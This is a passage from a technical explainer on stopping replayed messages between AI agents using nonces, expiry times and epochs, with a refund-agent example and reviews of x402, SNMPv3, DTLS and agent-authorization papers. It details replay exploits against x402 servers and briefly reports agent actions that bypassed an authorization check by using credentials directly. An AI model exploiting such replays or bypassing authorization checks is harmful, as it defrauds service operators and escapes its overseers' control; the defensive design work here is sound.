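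The stated guarantee requires only that the server keep the claim for K seconds, because the server will then find it whenever a copy arrives within that time. The proof uses the time window for later copies. Li and colleagues argue that these also fail, because the payment's timestamp is roughly the time at which the server first accepted it, so after K seconds the timestamp must be more than W seconds old.

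That step fails if the timestamp lies ahead of the server's clock, which the third premise allows. A payment dated W seconds ahead remains acceptable for 2W seconds, so K has to be at least 2W. (This is the P + F rule with both equal to W.) Take W = 60 seconds and K = 90 seconds, which satisfy all the premises:

| Seconds on the server's clock | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The server accepts a payment dated 60 and records the claim |
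| 90 | The claim lapses |
| Between 90 and 120 | A copy is still within 60 seconds of its timestamp, and the server has no claim on record, so it delivers again |
| After 120 | The server refuses every copy as too old |

In the model, the payer writes and signs the timestamp. An attacker on the network cannot change it, so they would have to wait for an honest payer whose clock is fast. A dishonest payer can choose a time 60 seconds ahead and get the resource twice for one payment. The theorem explicitly covers dishonest payers, so this attack falls within its threat model, though outside the K seconds it guarantees.

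Actual x402 payments on Ethereum-type blockchains work slightly differently. Avalanche's documentation explains that the payer signs a start time, validAfter, and an end time, validBefore, and the payment is good between them. A server should therefore keep its claim until validBefore. The two times are 65 seconds apart in a sample payment from PayAI, but x402repo's *Go EVM Exact Scheme v1* gives default windows of ten minutes for version 1 of the protocol and an hour for version 2. With the one-hour window, a server that remembers payments for only five minutes can forget a payment while most of the hour remains.

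The remedy that Li and colleagues recommend allows the same mistake. Their sample code refuses expired payments and then claims each payment for a fixed time, but no step shown ensures that the claim outlasts the payment. The blockchain still refuses to settle the same payment twice, so a late replay succeeds only against a server that delivers before settlement and does not look up the nonce on the blockchain during verification. None of the published replay tests covers this case, because they all sent their copies at the same moment instead of waiting for a claim to lapse.

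The theorem and its proof also differ in what the server records. In the theorem, the server records a payment together with a resource, so it would accept a payment already used for one resource as new if the payer presented it for another. In the proof, the server looks up the payment alone, so it would reject any reuse. None of the three kits tied a payment to a particular resource, and on one live service Li and colleagues could reuse a payment signed for one resource to obtain three others.

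x402's own software for the Solana blockchain has a more comfortable margin. Solana reports success even when someone submits the same transaction again, so a payment service could mistake one payment for several. The software therefore remembers each transaction for 120 seconds, about twice as long as a transaction normally remains valid. A transaction's age depends on a recent block that it has to cite. The payer cannot cite a block that does not exist yet, so F is zero and a memory of about 60 seconds would already be enough.

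### Wrong and altered clocks

If A's clock is ten minutes slow, a message with a five-minute lifetime has expired before B receives it. If A's clock is ten minutes fast, B rejects the message as premature. A larger δ tolerates larger clock errors, but each second added to δ adds two seconds to the retention time. Ratify allows about a minute, on the grounds that a clock further off than that is broken and the request should fail.

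An adversary who can set B's clock back can replay an expired message. Suppose B deletes the refund's nonce just after 09:05:30, and at 10:00 the adversary sets B's clock back to 09:02. The refund is valid again, and B has no record of having paid it. The retention rule assumes that B's clock never runs backwards. B can enforce this by saving the latest time its clock has shown and refusing all messages while the clock shows an earlier time, provided the saved time survives a restart.

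If the adversary instead sets A's clock a week ahead, A signs a refund dated next week. B refuses it today, but the adversary can keep it and deliver it a week later, when B will accept it. The short lifetime limits how long B will accept the message, but it doesn't ensure that A wrote it recently.

B can avoid clocks by sending A a random value and accepting only a signed message that contains it. This requires an extra exchange of messages and both agents to be available at the same time, so it does not suit instructions that wait in a queue.

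### Queued and long-running work

Agents often leave work for one another, and a message with a short lifetime can expire before the recipient reads it. If B is down for an hour, messages with a five-minute lifetime expire in its queue, and A has to sign them again.

Longer lifetimes avoid this, and a small receiver has enough memory for them. If messages lasted a week, the shop with 10,000 messages a day would need to hold about 70,000 nonces, or less than 10 MB at 120 bytes each. A receiver handling 10,000 messages a second would need about 725 GB for the same lifetime. For the shop, the main drawback is weaker protection against delay, because the adversary could hold back a refund message for six days and still get the refund paid.

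INK has one deadline for delivering a message and another for the request inside it. In the example from INK Protocol's *The INK Handshake*, an agent sends a meeting request that the other agent must receive within five minutes, but the request stays open for six and a half days. The longer deadline helps when an answer takes time, but not when the receiver is offline during those five minutes.

B also has to decide when to check the expiry time. If it accepts the refund at 09:04, puts it in an internal queue and pays at 11:00, the expiry time has not limited when the money moves. Where that matters, B should check x again immediately before paying. If the refund has expired by then, A has to sign a new one with a new nonce, because B has already recorded the old nonce.

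Renewal is another way to keep long tasks going. Under HDP's August draft, the issuer could sign a new token that named the old one as its parent and had a later expiry time. But the seven checks did not test whether a newer token existed, so the old one still passed until it expired. Cancelling a message before its expiry time requires another check, such as one on the epoch.

### Fast agents

An agent can do far more in five minutes than a person can. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) examines what this means for credentials, which an agent uses many times. If an authority revokes a credential that has L seconds left, an agent that performs v operations a second can still perform v × L operations with it. In one minute, a person who acts once a second can perform 60 operations, and an agent that acts 100 times a second can perform 6,000.

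Parakhin proposes limiting the number of operations instead. Each credential allows n operations, after which the agent has to ask the authority for a new one. The authority refuses if it has revoked the credential. The agent can therefore perform at most n unauthorized operations with each credential, however fast it works.

Parakhin compared four ways to stop an agent from using a revoked credential, in a simulation that advances in steps called ticks. The authority could broadcast the revocation, the agent could check with the authority at intervals, the credential could expire, or it could run out of operations. Each method ran ten times in each of three scenarios. The table gives the average number of unauthorized operations.

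| Scenario | Lifetime and operation limit | Broadcast | Periodic check | Expiry | Operation limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: ten agents, each with a 50% chance of acting in a tick | 120 ticks, 60 operations | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Sales: one agent, 100 operations per tick | 60 ticks, 50 operations | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Anomaly: five agents, one of which speeds up to 12 operations per tick | 3,000 ticks, 100 operations | 108.0 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16.0 |

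The operation limit allowed 120 times fewer unauthorized operations than expiry in the sales scenario, and 184 times fewer in the anomaly scenario. Both ratios follow largely from the settings. In the sales scenario, 100 operations per tick for 60 ticks gives 6,000 unauthorized operations under expiry, while the operation limit allows 50. In the anomaly scenario, the simulation stopped after 300 ticks, so a credential with a lifetime of 3,000 ticks could never expire. For the slow agents at the bank, the operation limit did slightly worse than expiry, but the settings favored expiry because the credentials had only 20 ticks left when they were revoked at tick 100.

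The argument is simple arithmetic and does not depend on the simulation. But an operation limit also has a weakness, since an agent that rarely acts could hold a revoked credential for months before using up its allowance. It makes sense to set both a time limit and an operation limit, and end the credential at whichever comes first.

A message that should take effect once needs an operation limit of one, which B enforces by remembering nonces, however fast the adversary sends copies. B should do the counting because an agent that tracks its own remaining operations, as each does in Parakhin's simulation, could ignore the count if compromised.

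## Epochs that only rise: retiring all earlier messages at once

An epoch number lets A cancel every message it has already sent, including those that have not expired. Suppose the shop discovers at 09:02 that a fault in A has made it sign thirty wrong refunds since 09:00, all with epoch e = 4. Nobody is sure how many have reached B, and B would accept the rest for another few minutes. The shop repairs A and moves it to epoch 5. Once B accepts a message from A with e = 5, it refuses every lower epoch from A, so it will not pay any of the wrong refunds that arrive after that.

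### The rule

For each sender, B stores E, the highest epoch it has accepted from that sender. When a message from A arrives, B verifies the signature and the recipient, then compares e with E:

- If e < E, B refuses the message.
- If e = E, B goes on to check the nonce and the expiry time.
- If e > E, B makes the same two checks. If it accepts the message, it saves e to disk as the new E and then discards A's nonces from older epochs.

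B must verify the signature first, because a forged epoch could shut out A's real messages just as a forged sequence number could.

B must also save E before it discards any nonces. If it discarded them first and crashed before saving E, it would restart with E = 4 and no record of the refund on order 17, so a replay of the refund message would succeed until that message expired. If B crashes after saving E, it only has some useless nonces left to delete.

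If B runs several workers, it has to compare the epoch and record the nonce in a single atomic step. Suppose worker 1 receives a copy of the old refund and finds that the message's epoch, 4, equals E. Before worker 1 looks up the nonce, worker 2 accepts a message from epoch 5, raises E and discards the nonces of epoch 4. Worker 1 then fails to find 8c1f07d2 and pays again. The set-if-absent operation does not prevent this, because the nonce is absent by then.

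### What the number saves and what it misses

Ghosh's receiver stores up to 4,096 nonces per sender, which take 64 KB at 16 bytes each. An 8-byte epoch replaces the nonces of all earlier epochs. B has to keep it indefinitely, but a receiver with a million senders needs only 8 MB for their epochs, compared with about 65 GB for a million full nonce memories.

The epoch check does not catch repeats within the current epoch. If A is still in epoch 4 when the second copy of the refund arrives, e equals E and B has to rely on the nonce. The check also does not limit a message's age, since A might stay in epoch 4 for a year.

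If A started a new epoch with every message, B would need to remember only E and the one nonce it had accepted in that epoch. But this would work much like a strict counter, and B would refuse any message that arrived after one sent later.

The other gap affects receivers that have not learned of the rise. Each receiver keeps its own E for A, so a message that raises E at B does not change E at C.

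### Who raises the number, and why

Designers use "epoch" for several different numbers, and a stale value means something different in each case.

| What the epoch counts | Who raises it, and when | What a stale value shows |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's restarts | The sender, when it starts up | The sender wrote the message before its latest restart |
| The receiver's restarts | The receiver, when it starts up | The sender did not know of the receiver's latest restart |
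| Generations of keys | A party to the conversation, when keys change | The sender used keys that somebody has since replaced |
| Ticks from a shared source | A third party, at intervals | The sender had not received the latest tick |
| Versions of an agent's authority | The system that grants permissions, when they change | The agent's permissions have changed since the system approved the action |

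Keeping a message counter across restarts can mean writing to disk for every message. An epoch reduces this to one write per restart. Each time sender A starts up, it adds one to its epoch and numbers its messages from 1 again. Receiver B treats message 1 of epoch 5 as later than message 9,000 of epoch 4.

A receiver can lose both its nonces and its clock when it restarts. SNMPv3, a protocol for managing network equipment such as routers, deals with this by counting the receiver's restarts. *RFC 3414* (Blumenthal and Wijnen, 2002) requires each device to keep this count, called its "boots", in storage that survives a power cut. At every restart, the device adds one to the count and starts timing in seconds from zero. Anyone who sends the device a command must include both numbers in the authenticated message. The device refuses the command if the boot count differs from its own or if the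 seconds differ by more than 150.

The device therefore needs no clock that keeps running while the power is off. A command recorded before the restart fails because its boot count is out of date. Within the 150-second window, however, a copy passes both tests. Blumenthal and Wijnen point to a separate serial number for detecting replay or reordering of commands that change settings.

When the device sends an alarm, it includes its own boot count, which serves as the sender's restart count. The receiver accepts an alarm with a higher count than it has on record, so the device can report problems immediately after restarting. But anyone sending the device a command after a restart has to learn the new count before the device will accept the command, which is awkward for agents that communicate through queues.

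Datagram TLS (DTLS) adapts TLS for packets that may get lost or arrive out of order. In DTLS 1.3, an IETF standard, the sender raises the epoch by one whenever it changes its keys. Packet numbers restart from zero in each epoch, so the receiver needs a separate sliding window for each epoch.

An encrypted DTLS packet carries only the last two binary digits of its epoch, so epochs 3 and 7 look the same. This is safe because a packet from epoch 3 fails verification with epoch 7's keys. Once the receiver has deleted the old keys, it could not accept an old packet even if it forgot the epoch number. B has no such safeguard when A keeps the same signing key across epochs. If B lost E, A's old messages would still pass verification.

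Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a protocol for encrypted group conversations, starts a new epoch when a member commits a change such as adding or removing someone or replacing keys. A message with a stale epoch shows that the sender had not yet processed the latest change and may still regard a removed member as part of the group. If two members try to start the next epoch at the same time, the group must settle on one of the two changes.

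A similar conflict arises when two of agent A's workers both raise its epoch from 4 to 5 for separate reasons. The later rise doesn't cancel messages the other worker has already signed in epoch 5, so one component should assign all of A's epoch numbers.

Remote attestation lets one machine prove to another what software it is running. The IETF's *RFC 9334* compares three ways to show that such a proof is recent: a signed timestamp, a random value from the verifier, and an "epoch ID" that a third party sends to everybody at intervals. With epoch IDs, the machine puts the latest one it has received into its proof, and the verifier checks that this ID is recent. Only the third party needs a clock. The verifier stores a few recent IDs however many machines report to it, whereas with random values it must track every value it issues.

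Epoch IDs do not have to be rising numbers. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, defines several formats for them, including a rising counter. Each receiver should track the highest counter value it has accepted. The draft's term for the third party is "Epoch Bell". Many senders can use the same marker, and each can use it many times, so a marker does not show whether a message is a repeat. Where each exchange must be unique, the draft advises adding a nonce.

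An attacker who obtains A's key can manipulate only A's epoch, but one who obtains the key of the shared source, the Epoch Bell, can issue markers that every receiver accepts as fresh. Regular ticks also let observers infer which messages belong to the same epoch. The July 2026 revision of the IETF's *Epoch Markers* therefore suggests making the intervals irregular or varying the counter's steps, but warns that too much variation in timing can make distant participants' messages fail.

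**Authority versions.** *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) attaches an epoch to what an agent is currently allowed to do. In one example, the system approves a trading order under epoch 41 and queues it. New evidence then leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit, which raises the epoch to 42. When a worker tries to submit the order, the system refuses it because epoch 41 is no longer current. The agent must get approval again, even though nobody has edited the policy.

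This epoch rises only when the agent's permissions change, so unrelated events do not invalidate its orders. But it rises whether permissions widen or narrow, and an order can therefore need fresh approval even though the new permissions would allow it. Shajari tested the refusal of stale orders at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker, so the evidence comes from one implementation in one field.

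The authority epoch lets the shop cancel A's messages if an attacker takes over A. The attacker will not raise A's own epoch to cancel messages they have just signed, so the shop needs a number that A does not control. B has to accept increases in that number from the system that grants A's permissions.

The example of the queued order also shows that if B queues the refund internally, it should recheck the epoch as well as the expiry time just before paying. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) points out that a revocation can arrive after an agent last checked its permissions, so the service must check them when it commits the action. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, issue a ticket at approval and verify it against the current state at commit. All 168 of their tests of the commit step gave the expected outcome.

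### Messages in transit when the epoch rises

Raising the epoch can also cancel messages that nobody wanted to cancel. Suppose A signs a correct refund for order 18 in epoch 4, restarts, and sends a message in epoch 5 that reaches B before the refund does. B raises E to 5 and then refuses the refund.

The simplest remedy is to do the work again. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), a design for governing what agents do, rejects work that a change of authority has made stale, updates the agent and reruns the task. In the refund example, A only has to sign the message again with a new nonce and the new epoch. If B confirms that E is now 5 and that B has not paid order 18, A does not have to wait for the old message to expire, because B will refuse it whenever it arrives.

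If the rise is not urgent, A can first wait for everything it sent in epoch 4 to arrive. In DTLS 1.3's version of this rule, the sender may use its new keys only after the receiver has acknowledged the key change. Benjamin (2024), in *RFC Errata*, reported a problem with this version, and slides from an IETF meeting illustrate it. A server sends one message before the announcement of new keys and another after it. The client receives only the announcement, acknowledges it and later drops the old epoch. The server cannot resend the two lost messages, because the standard requires it to resend them under the old keys. The proposed fix is to change keys only after the client has acknowledged the announcement and everything before it, and to send no messages of this kind in the old epoch after the announcement.

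B can also accept the previous epoch for a short time after the rise. DTLS receivers may keep old keys for up to TCP's "maximum segment lifetime", which is two minutes by default. *Forward Secrecy*, part of the documentation for the MLS library OpenMLS, describes keeping the secrets of past epochs for a while so that group members can still read late messages. But an attacker who breaks into a member's device during that time may be able to read more of the old conversation.

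When ticks come from a shared source, the right grace period depends on how unevenly they arrive. Suppose the source sends a tick every 60 seconds and the slowest party receives each one 90 seconds after the fastest. A slow sender can then be two ticks behind a fast receiver, so the receiver must accept the current tick and the two before it. A sender could write a message just after one tick and have it accepted almost three minutes later. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine could exploit such a delay by producing its proof while its software was sound and releasing it after the software had changed.

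A grace period has two drawbacks for B. B has to keep the nonces of epoch 4 until the period ends, or it would accept repeats of messages from that epoch. The cancellation also takes effect later, so with a two-minute grace period the adversary could keep delivering the thirty wrong refunds for two minutes after B heard of epoch 5.

A grace period therefore suits a routine restart or change of keys but defeats the purpose of an emergency cancellation. To distinguish these cases, A can sign two numbers, its current epoch and the lowest epoch B should still accept. These would be 5 and 4 after a routine restart, and 5 and 5 after the faulty refunds.

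### A sender that forgets its epoch

Suppose A's disk fails and the shop restores A from an old backup, in which its epoch is 2. B has E = 4, so it refuses everything A signs. B cannot accept these messages just because their signatures are valid, since messages replayed from the original epoch 2 would also have valid signatures.

A can ask B for E and continue from E + 1. B should sign its answer together with a random value A just sent. Otherwise the adversary could replay an older answer with a lower number, and B would keep rejecting A's messages. A must also ask its other receivers and start above the highest answer, since a number high enough for B may be too low for C. If A cannot reach them all, it can switch to a new signing key, for which every receiver starts a new record.

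SNMPv3 has a harsher rule for a device that cannot determine its own boot count. The device must set the count to the maximum, 2,147,483,647, where it stays, and then refuse every authenticated message. According to Blumenthal and Wijnen, somebody has to visit the device and give it either a new identifier or new keys for all its users.

The harshness makes sense because this number protects the receiver. If the device guessed a count it had used before, it could accept commands recorded during that period once its seconds counter came within 150 of the values in those commands. A sender that guesses its own epoch too low only risks having its messages refused.

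### A sender that jumps to the highest number

A cannot use up its epochs by restarting too often. Blumenthal and Wijnen calculate that a device restarting once a second would take about 68 years to reach the SNMPv3 maximum. But a single signed message can contain the highest possible epoch. If B accepts it, A has no higher number left and can never again cancel its earlier messages. If A goes back to its normal numbering, B refuses all its messages.

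An attacker who briefly holds A's key can do this deliberately, and an ordinary bug can do something similar. Some senders might use the time in seconds since 1970 as their epoch, so that they have nothing to remember after a restart. If a faulty update supplied milliseconds instead, B would save a number a thousand times too large, and A's normal numbering would take about 57,000 years to catch up.

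B can limit the damage by refusing any epoch that is more than, for example, 1,000 above E. This does little to protect a 32-bit epoch, which an attacker sending 10,000 messages a second could still raise to its maximum in about 4.3 million steps, or seven minutes. With a 64-bit epoch, the same attack would take about 58,000 years. However, B will also refuse A's genuine messages if A has raised its epoch more than 1,000 times since B last heard from it. A small limit also rules out using the time in seconds as the epoch, since an hour's silence would produce a jump of 3,600.

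DTLS places its limit on the sender instead. According to text Benjamin quotes in another report, senders must not let the epoch exceed 2^48 − 1, but receivers must not enforce this, so that a later version can change the limit. This guards against a correct sender overusing keys, but it would not protect B from a compromised A, which could ignore the limit.

Once B has saved a number that is far too high, A needs a new key and a new epoch count. After a compromise, the shop has to replace the key anyway, and B must stop accepting the old one. If the cause was only a bug, an administrator could lower E by hand instead, but that would make every unexpired message from the epochs in between acceptable again, and B has already discarded the nonces it would need to detect repeats.

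### A receiver that misses the rise

A may move to epoch 5 while C, the shop's second payment agent, is cut off from the network. C still has E = 4 and keeps accepting messages from epoch 4. An adversary can cause this by blocking every epoch 5 message to C and letting older ones through. The IETF's *RFC 9334* describes the same attack, in which an adversary selectively drops epoch IDs to keep the victim in a past epoch. A transport that detects missing or reordered messages mitigates these attacks, but an adversary can still delay the IDs.

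*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) separates raising the epoch from enforcing the change. The issuer first retires the old epoch, after which nobody can grant new permissions under it. Each service that carries out actions must then install a "fence", a local barrier that refuses anything from the retired epoch. Until a service installs its fence, it can still carry out an action that an agent scheduled earlier.

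In their tests, which used no outside services, the late action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the epoch. It was rejected in two runs that added the fence, in another with a restart, and in another with an outdated process. Seven runs are few, but the result follows from the design, because a service without a fence had no basis for rejecting the action.

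Even after A has moved to epoch 5, the shop therefore needs confirmation from every receiver before it can assume that A's old messages will no longer be accepted. Parakhin describes the problem with waiting for every confirmation. Every token is a cached copy of a permission, and if an authority tries to invalidate all the copies before it reports success, a single offline agent makes the process either hang or continue with a valid copy still in circulation. Zhu and Wang report such a case as "indeterminate", and a timeout never changes that to a success. This result does not stop C from paying, but the shop's staff can see from it that C still might, and can block C's account at the bank.

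Even confirmation from every receiver covers only actions that pass through the check. *Authority at Commit Time* reports a test in which eight actions bypassed the check by using credentials directly. The system's own records could not reveal them, but an independent external journal revealed all eight.

### Whether an accurate clock makes epochs unnecessary

One could object that epochs are a substitute for good clocks. SNMPv3 devices count restarts so that they don't need a clock that runs when the power is off. Epoch IDs likewise work for secure hardware that has no trustworthy clock of its own, where the IETF's *RFC 9334* says signed timestamps may not be possible. Agents usually run on servers with accurate clocks, so if every message expires after five minutes, nobody has to store, raise or recover an epoch to retire old messages.

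This is a good argument against using epochs merely to show that a message is recent. But a clock cannot account for an event that occurs before the message expires. The shop found the fault at 09:02, but B would accept a refund signed at 09:00 until 09:05:30. If messages had a lifetime of a week so they could wait in a queue, the shop would be exposed for a week. Shajari's queued order has the same problem, since no clock would show that the agent's trading limit had changed.

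The shop could cancel individual messages without an epoch. A would send B a list of nonces, and B would record them as already used. This is better than raising the epoch when A wants to withdraw one refund and leave the others alone. But A needs a complete list of what it has signed, which a faulty agent may not have.

A could also tell B to refuse every message that A issued before 09:02. This in effect uses the issue time as an epoch, and the message needs no extra field. But if A's clock was ahead when it signed a refund, the refund could carry an issue time after 09:02, and B would accept it. With epochs, B would refuse that refund once it had moved to epoch 5, because the refund would still carry e = 4.

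Raising the epoch cancels unexpired messages only if B learns of the change, and an adversary who controls the network can prevent that. B would then keep accepting the wrong refunds until they expire, so A still needs to give its messages an expiry time.

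## How the three checks combine, and which replay each one stops

B runs all three checks on every message and acts on it only if it passes every one. The nonce check also depends on the other two, because B can safely delete a nonce only once a copy of the message would fail the expiry or epoch check.

### The combined rule

For each sender s, B keeps the nonce memory Seen[s] and the highest accepted epoch E[s]. When a message (s, r, e, n, t, x, c) arrives with signature σ, B takes these steps:

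```
1. if σ does not verify under s's public key:   refuse
2. if r is not B:                               refuse
   -- begin atomic step --
3. if e < E[s]:                                 refuse
4. now = B's clock
   if t > now + δ or now > x + δ or x − t > L:  refuse
5. if n is in Seen[s]:                          refuse
6. add n to Seen[s], with epoch e and deletion time x + δ
   if e > E[s]: set E[s] = e
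   -- end atomic step --
7. act on c
```

B deletes a nonce only when its clock has passed the nonce's deletion time or when E[s] has risen above the nonce's epoch.

Refusing a message here means not acting on it, but B can still answer. *Efficient At-Most-Once Messages Based on Synchronized Clocks* (Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski, 1990) describes a receiver that stores its reply to each call. If a copy of the call arrives while the receiver is still working, it acknowledges the copy, and if the work is done, it sends the stored reply again. If B did the same, A could resend the same refund message after losing B's reply and learn that B had paid, without risking a second payment. However, B should send the stored reply only to A. When a merchant sells a file through x402, for example, the file is the reply, so resending it to anyone with a copy of the payment would give the file away.

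### Why the steps come in this order

B changes its records only in step 6, after the message has passed every check. Steps 3 to 5 only read the records, so their order does not affect which messages B accepts, and a designer can start with the one that needs the least computation. *aiAuthZ* checks the time before the signature. Laws and colleagues check the signature first, then the agents' identities, the task's terms, the deadline and finally the record of earlier messages. Both designs record the message last. B can safely read the time early as long as it verifies the signature before relying on it. Blumenthal and Wijnen explain that an SNMPv3 receiver can trust a message's time values because it has already checked the integrity of the whole message.

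If B records a nonce too early, it can later reject a genuine message from A. Suppose A's clock is two minutes fast, so that B receives a message at 12:00 with an issue time of 12:02. B rejects it as premature. If A resends the same bytes at 12:02, B can accept them only if it did not record the nonce on the first attempt.

Checking a nonce early and recording it much later creates a different risk, because a second copy of the message can pass the check before the nonce is recorded. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tests healthcare agents that pass requests along a chain. Each request has one nonce, and the authorization behind it has another. The receiving agent records the request's nonce once the identity, freshness, content and signature checks have succeeded. It also checks the authorization's nonce early, but the insurance agent records that nonce only after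 the rest of the request has proved valid. Any design of this kind has to record the nonce with a set-if-absent operation, to avoid the race that let two workers pay the same refund.

Some databases can set a nonce if it is absent but cannot check the clock and the epoch in the same atomic step. B can then run steps 3 to 5, claim the nonce, and check the expiry time and the epoch again before acting. Suppose a worker is handling a copy of the refund when another process deletes the refund's nonce. The worker's claim then succeeds. But B deletes a nonce only after the message has expired or after saving a higher epoch, so the worker finds one of these on the second check and refuses the copy. A genuine message will occasionally expire between the two checks, and A will have to sign it again.

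B records before it acts so that a crash in between loses a payment instead of doubling it. Lampson, Lynch and Søgaard-Andersen, in *Correctness of At-Most-Once Message Delivery Protocols*, make the same choice because people generally consider a lost message less damaging than a duplicate. They also point out that to deliver every message exactly once despite crashes, a receiver must change something in permanent storage for each one. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a design for confining AI coding agents in which a broker checks the agents' signed requests to use tools and writes each request's nonce to disk before treating the request as authentic.

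If the action is a change to B's database, B can record the nonce and perform the action in one transaction, so a crash undoes both or neither. *ZK-ACE* (2026), a method for authorizing blockchain transactions, assumes this in its proof of replay resistance and excludes crashes that undo only part of a transaction. The shop's payments happen at a bank, outside B's database, so B has to record the nonce either before or after the payment.

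### Why B can forget on schedule

The simplest published argument for deleting old records is a lemma about agents that pass a task along a chain. In the protocol of Laws and colleagues, the user signs an identifier and a deadline D for each task, and the agents number the steps. An agent that accepts step i of a task records the pair (task, i) and refuses any later message with the same pair. It may delete the pair once D has passed.

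An honest agent executes at most one step for each pair (Lemma 1). While the pair is on record, the agent rejects any repeat as a duplicate. It deletes the pair only after the deadline D, and from then on it rejects any repeat as expired.

This works only if nobody can attach a later deadline to an old step. Each agent therefore compares the deadline in the message it receives with the one in the user's original signed request. It also uses its own clock to check whether the deadline has passed and to decide when to delete, so the lemma holds even if other agents' clocks disagree.

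The lemma covers one agent at a time. A malicious agent can send the same step to two honest agents, and each will accept it once. An auditor who later obtains both signed messages can prove who sent them. Laws and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol detects such forks but does not prevent them.

B has two reasons for deleting a nonce, so the proof needs three cases. Suppose B has accepted message m, and a copy arrives later. The copy must have the same nonce, epoch and expiry time, because changing any of them would invalidate the signature.

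1. If the nonce is still in Seen[s], the copy fails the nonce check.
2. If B deleted the nonce because its clock had passed x + δ, the clock still reads later than x + δ, and the copy fails the expiry check.
3. If B deleted the nonce because E[s] had risen above e, E[s] is still above e, and the copy fails the epoch check.

B deletes nonces for no other reason, so it never accepts m twice.

The lifetime limit L plays no part in this proof, and neither does the test for messages dated in the future. They keep the retention time within L + 2δ, which limits storage, and they limit how late a message can arrive. The proof does not depend on A's honesty either. If A uses a nonce twice, B refuses a genuine message, which is a nuisance but not a repeat. The proof does rest on these assumptions:

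- Nobody else can sign as A, and A's signature covers all seven fields.
- B checks and records each message in one atomic step, or looks again after claiming the nonce.
- All processes that accept messages for B share the same nonces, epochs and clock.
- B's clock never runs backwards, and E[s] never falls.
- B loses no nonces or epochs through a crash, a full memory or a restored backup.

B also has to recognise a copy by its nonce, not by the exact bytes that arrived. Li and colleagues warn that a server could miss a replay if it remembers a hash of the raw payment header, because a change in spacing or field order gives a different hash for the same payment. Ghosh similarly found that lenient software accepts several spellings of one signature in base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. B's nonce check would still catch a respelled copy, because the nonce inside the signed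 message stays the same.

The assumption about the clock is avoidable. In Liskov and colleagues' protocol, the receiver stores the timestamp of the last message it accepted on each connection. When it deletes old entries, it raises a general limit to the newest timestamp it has deleted. If a message arrives on a connection with no entry, the receiver accepts it only if its timestamp is later than that limit. A copy of a message it accepted earlier on that connection always fails this test, even if the clock is wrong. A wrong clock only makes the receiver refuse more genuine messages.

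Lampson and colleagues later formally proved that this protocol and the handshake TCP uses to open connections are correct. They treated both as versions of one scheme, in which the receiver has a set of "good" identifiers that it has never accepted. It accepts a message only if the message's identifier is in the set, and then removes that identifier. B's rule has the same structure. A message stops being good when B accepts it, when it expires or when B retires its epoch, and under the assumptions above nothing makes it good again.

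### One refund in three situations

In this example, L = 300 seconds, δ = 30 seconds, and the two agents' clocks agree. A, now in epoch 7, signs a refund at 12:00:00 that expires at 12:05:00. If B accepts it, B may delete the refund's nonce just after 12:05:30. The table shows what happens to the refund in three separate situations.

| Situation | B's clock | What arrives | Epoch | Time | Nonce | Result |
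|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restart | 12:00:02 | The refund | Pass | Pass | Pass | B pays |
| | 12:01:00 | A copy | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | B refuses |
| | 12:10:00 | A copy | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | B refuses |
| A restarts | 12:00:02 | The refund | Pass | Pass | Pass | B pays |
| | 12:02:00 | A's first message from epoch 8 | Pass | Pass | Pass | B accepts it, saves E = 8 and discards epoch 7's nonces |
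| | 12:03:00 | A copy of the refund | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | B refuses |
| Adversary withholds the refund | 12:04:00 | The refund, for the first time | Pass | Pass | Pass | B pays |

Each copy here fails exactly one check. The copy at 12:10 passes the nonce check because B no longer stores the nonce. The copy at 12:03 passes the time check because the refund has not expired, and it passes the nonce check because B discarded the nonce a minute earlier.

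In the last situation, B pays four minutes after A signed. B can see the message's age from its issue time, but can't tell whether an adversary or a slow queue delayed it. The checks only limit the delay. If the clocks are accurate, the adversary can delay the refund until 12:05:30. If A's clock runs 30 seconds fast, the limit is L + 2δ, or six minutes after A signed. Blumenthal and Wijnen likewise describe SNMPv3's 150-second window as an upper limit on acceptable delivery delay, and warn that it doesn't protect against someone who suppresses a message altogether.

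A shorter lifetime gives the adversary less time, but it must still be long enough for honest messages to arrive. Liskov and colleagues calculate that, when a sender resends unanswered messages, the receiver must allow at least the difference between the clocks, plus the time until the last resend, plus the time the last copy takes to arrive. Suppose A resends the refund for up to 60 seconds and delivery takes at most 10. Since δ already covers the difference between the clocks, L should be at least 70 seconds. For their own system, Liskov and colleagues assumed that a message could take up to two minutes to cross the network, and chose five minutes.

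### What happens without each check

Without the nonce check, the copy at 12:01 gets through, and so does every other copy until 12:05:30.

Without the expiry check, B accepts the copy at 12:10 because it deleted the nonce at 12:05:30. B could reject this copy if it kept its nonces, but it would then have to store one for every message A had sent in the current epoch. The adversary could also still hold back a new message and deliver it at any time before A next changed its epoch.

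Without the epoch check, B accepts the copy at 12:03, again because it has discarded the nonce. If B ignored epochs entirely, it would have no reason to discard the nonce at 12:02, and the nonce check would reject the copy as before. But the shop could no longer cancel messages that A signed before 12:02 and that had not yet reached B.

Only the nonce check stops repeats of a message that is still usable. Expiry times and epochs let B discard nonces, and they also stop some messages that B has never seen.

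| Check | What it stops | What B stores | What it depends on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Copies that arrive after B accepts the message and before B deletes the nonce | One entry for each recent message | Atomic recording in a shared, complete memory | Late first deliveries, and copies of forgotten messages |
| Expiry time | Any message, new or repeated, after x + δ | The latest reading of its clock | A clock that never runs backwards | Repeats and delays before x + δ |
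| Epoch | Any message from an older epoch, once B accepts a newer one | One number for each sender | A number that never falls, and news of the rise reaching B | Repeats and delays within the current epoch |

B can also make the checks overlap. If it keeps nonces for an hour when six minutes would be enough, the copy at 12:10 fails both the expiry check and the nonce check, so B does not pay twice even if one of them is faulty.

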